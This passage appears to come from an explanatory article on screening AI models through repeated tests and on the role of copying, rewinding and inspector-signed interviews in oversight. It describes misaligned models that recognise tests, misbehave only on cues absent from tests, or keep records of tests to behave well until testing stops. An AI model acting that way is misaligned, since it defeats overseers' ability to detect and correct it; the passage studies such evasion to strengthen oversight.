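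A model that sometimes recognises tests can still fail them. Chen and colleagues prove that screening works with enough tests if every clue a model might see appears in the tests with at least some minimum frequency. Suppose a slow database is common in real use but appears in only 1% of tests. A model that misbehaves whenever the database is slow would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 independent tests.

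Repeated testing doesn't help if a model behaves perfectly until it sees a clue that never appears in a test. The developer can include some of these clues by copying the inputs from a real job into a test, but the copied inputs stop being useful once the model does something that would have changed what happened next.

The developer also has to grade the tests correctly. Checking a mathematical proof is fairly easy, but judging a business plan that takes a year to carry out is not. Chen and colleagues point out that the most valuable tasks may often be the hardest to simulate and grade. The model may also consider more than a single decision, and may be more willing to misbehave if it expects a similar model to replace it after a failure.

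### What a legitimate overseer loses

Preventing all copying would protect the inspector's interview, but it would also prevent most of these tests. In the example with R = 4, a misaligned model has a 40% chance of passing a single test and a 0.4% chance of passing 20. If the model can run only once, the overseer can't test it at all before giving it the real task. A model that keeps a permanent record of its tests could behave well until they stop.

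Auditors also depend on copies, which let them repeat an interview often enough to find a rare answer and rewind the model so that one question doesn't influence the next.

Operators and investigators also need saved states so that they can rewind a model after something goes wrong. If an attacker inserts false instructions into an agent's memory on Wednesday, its operator may want to restore Tuesday's version. An investigator may want to return to the moment before a harmful action and change one message at a time to find the cause.

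Memory erasure may also raise an ethical problem. Chen and colleagues note that some researchers think AI systems may soon have interests that matter morally, in which case it may be wrong to run them repeatedly with altered memories.

Honest tests can also make real interviews harder, because a model has more reason to doubt the real inspector if its developer often sends false ones to find out whether it leaks secrets. Fresh signatures would reduce this doubt, provided the inspector never signs the developer's tests. When she wants to test the model herself, she can sign the staged interviews and receive the encrypted replies, so an admission still reaches only her.

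A sealed machine could allow copying only with the inspector's approval. It could start 20 test copies from a state saved before her private interview, send her all their replies, and then delete the copies. The copies would contain nothing from the interview, and the company couldn't question them. For repairs, she could approve restoring an earlier version and record the change. The company would depend on her to restore its model, and if she lost her signing key, its backups might be useless.
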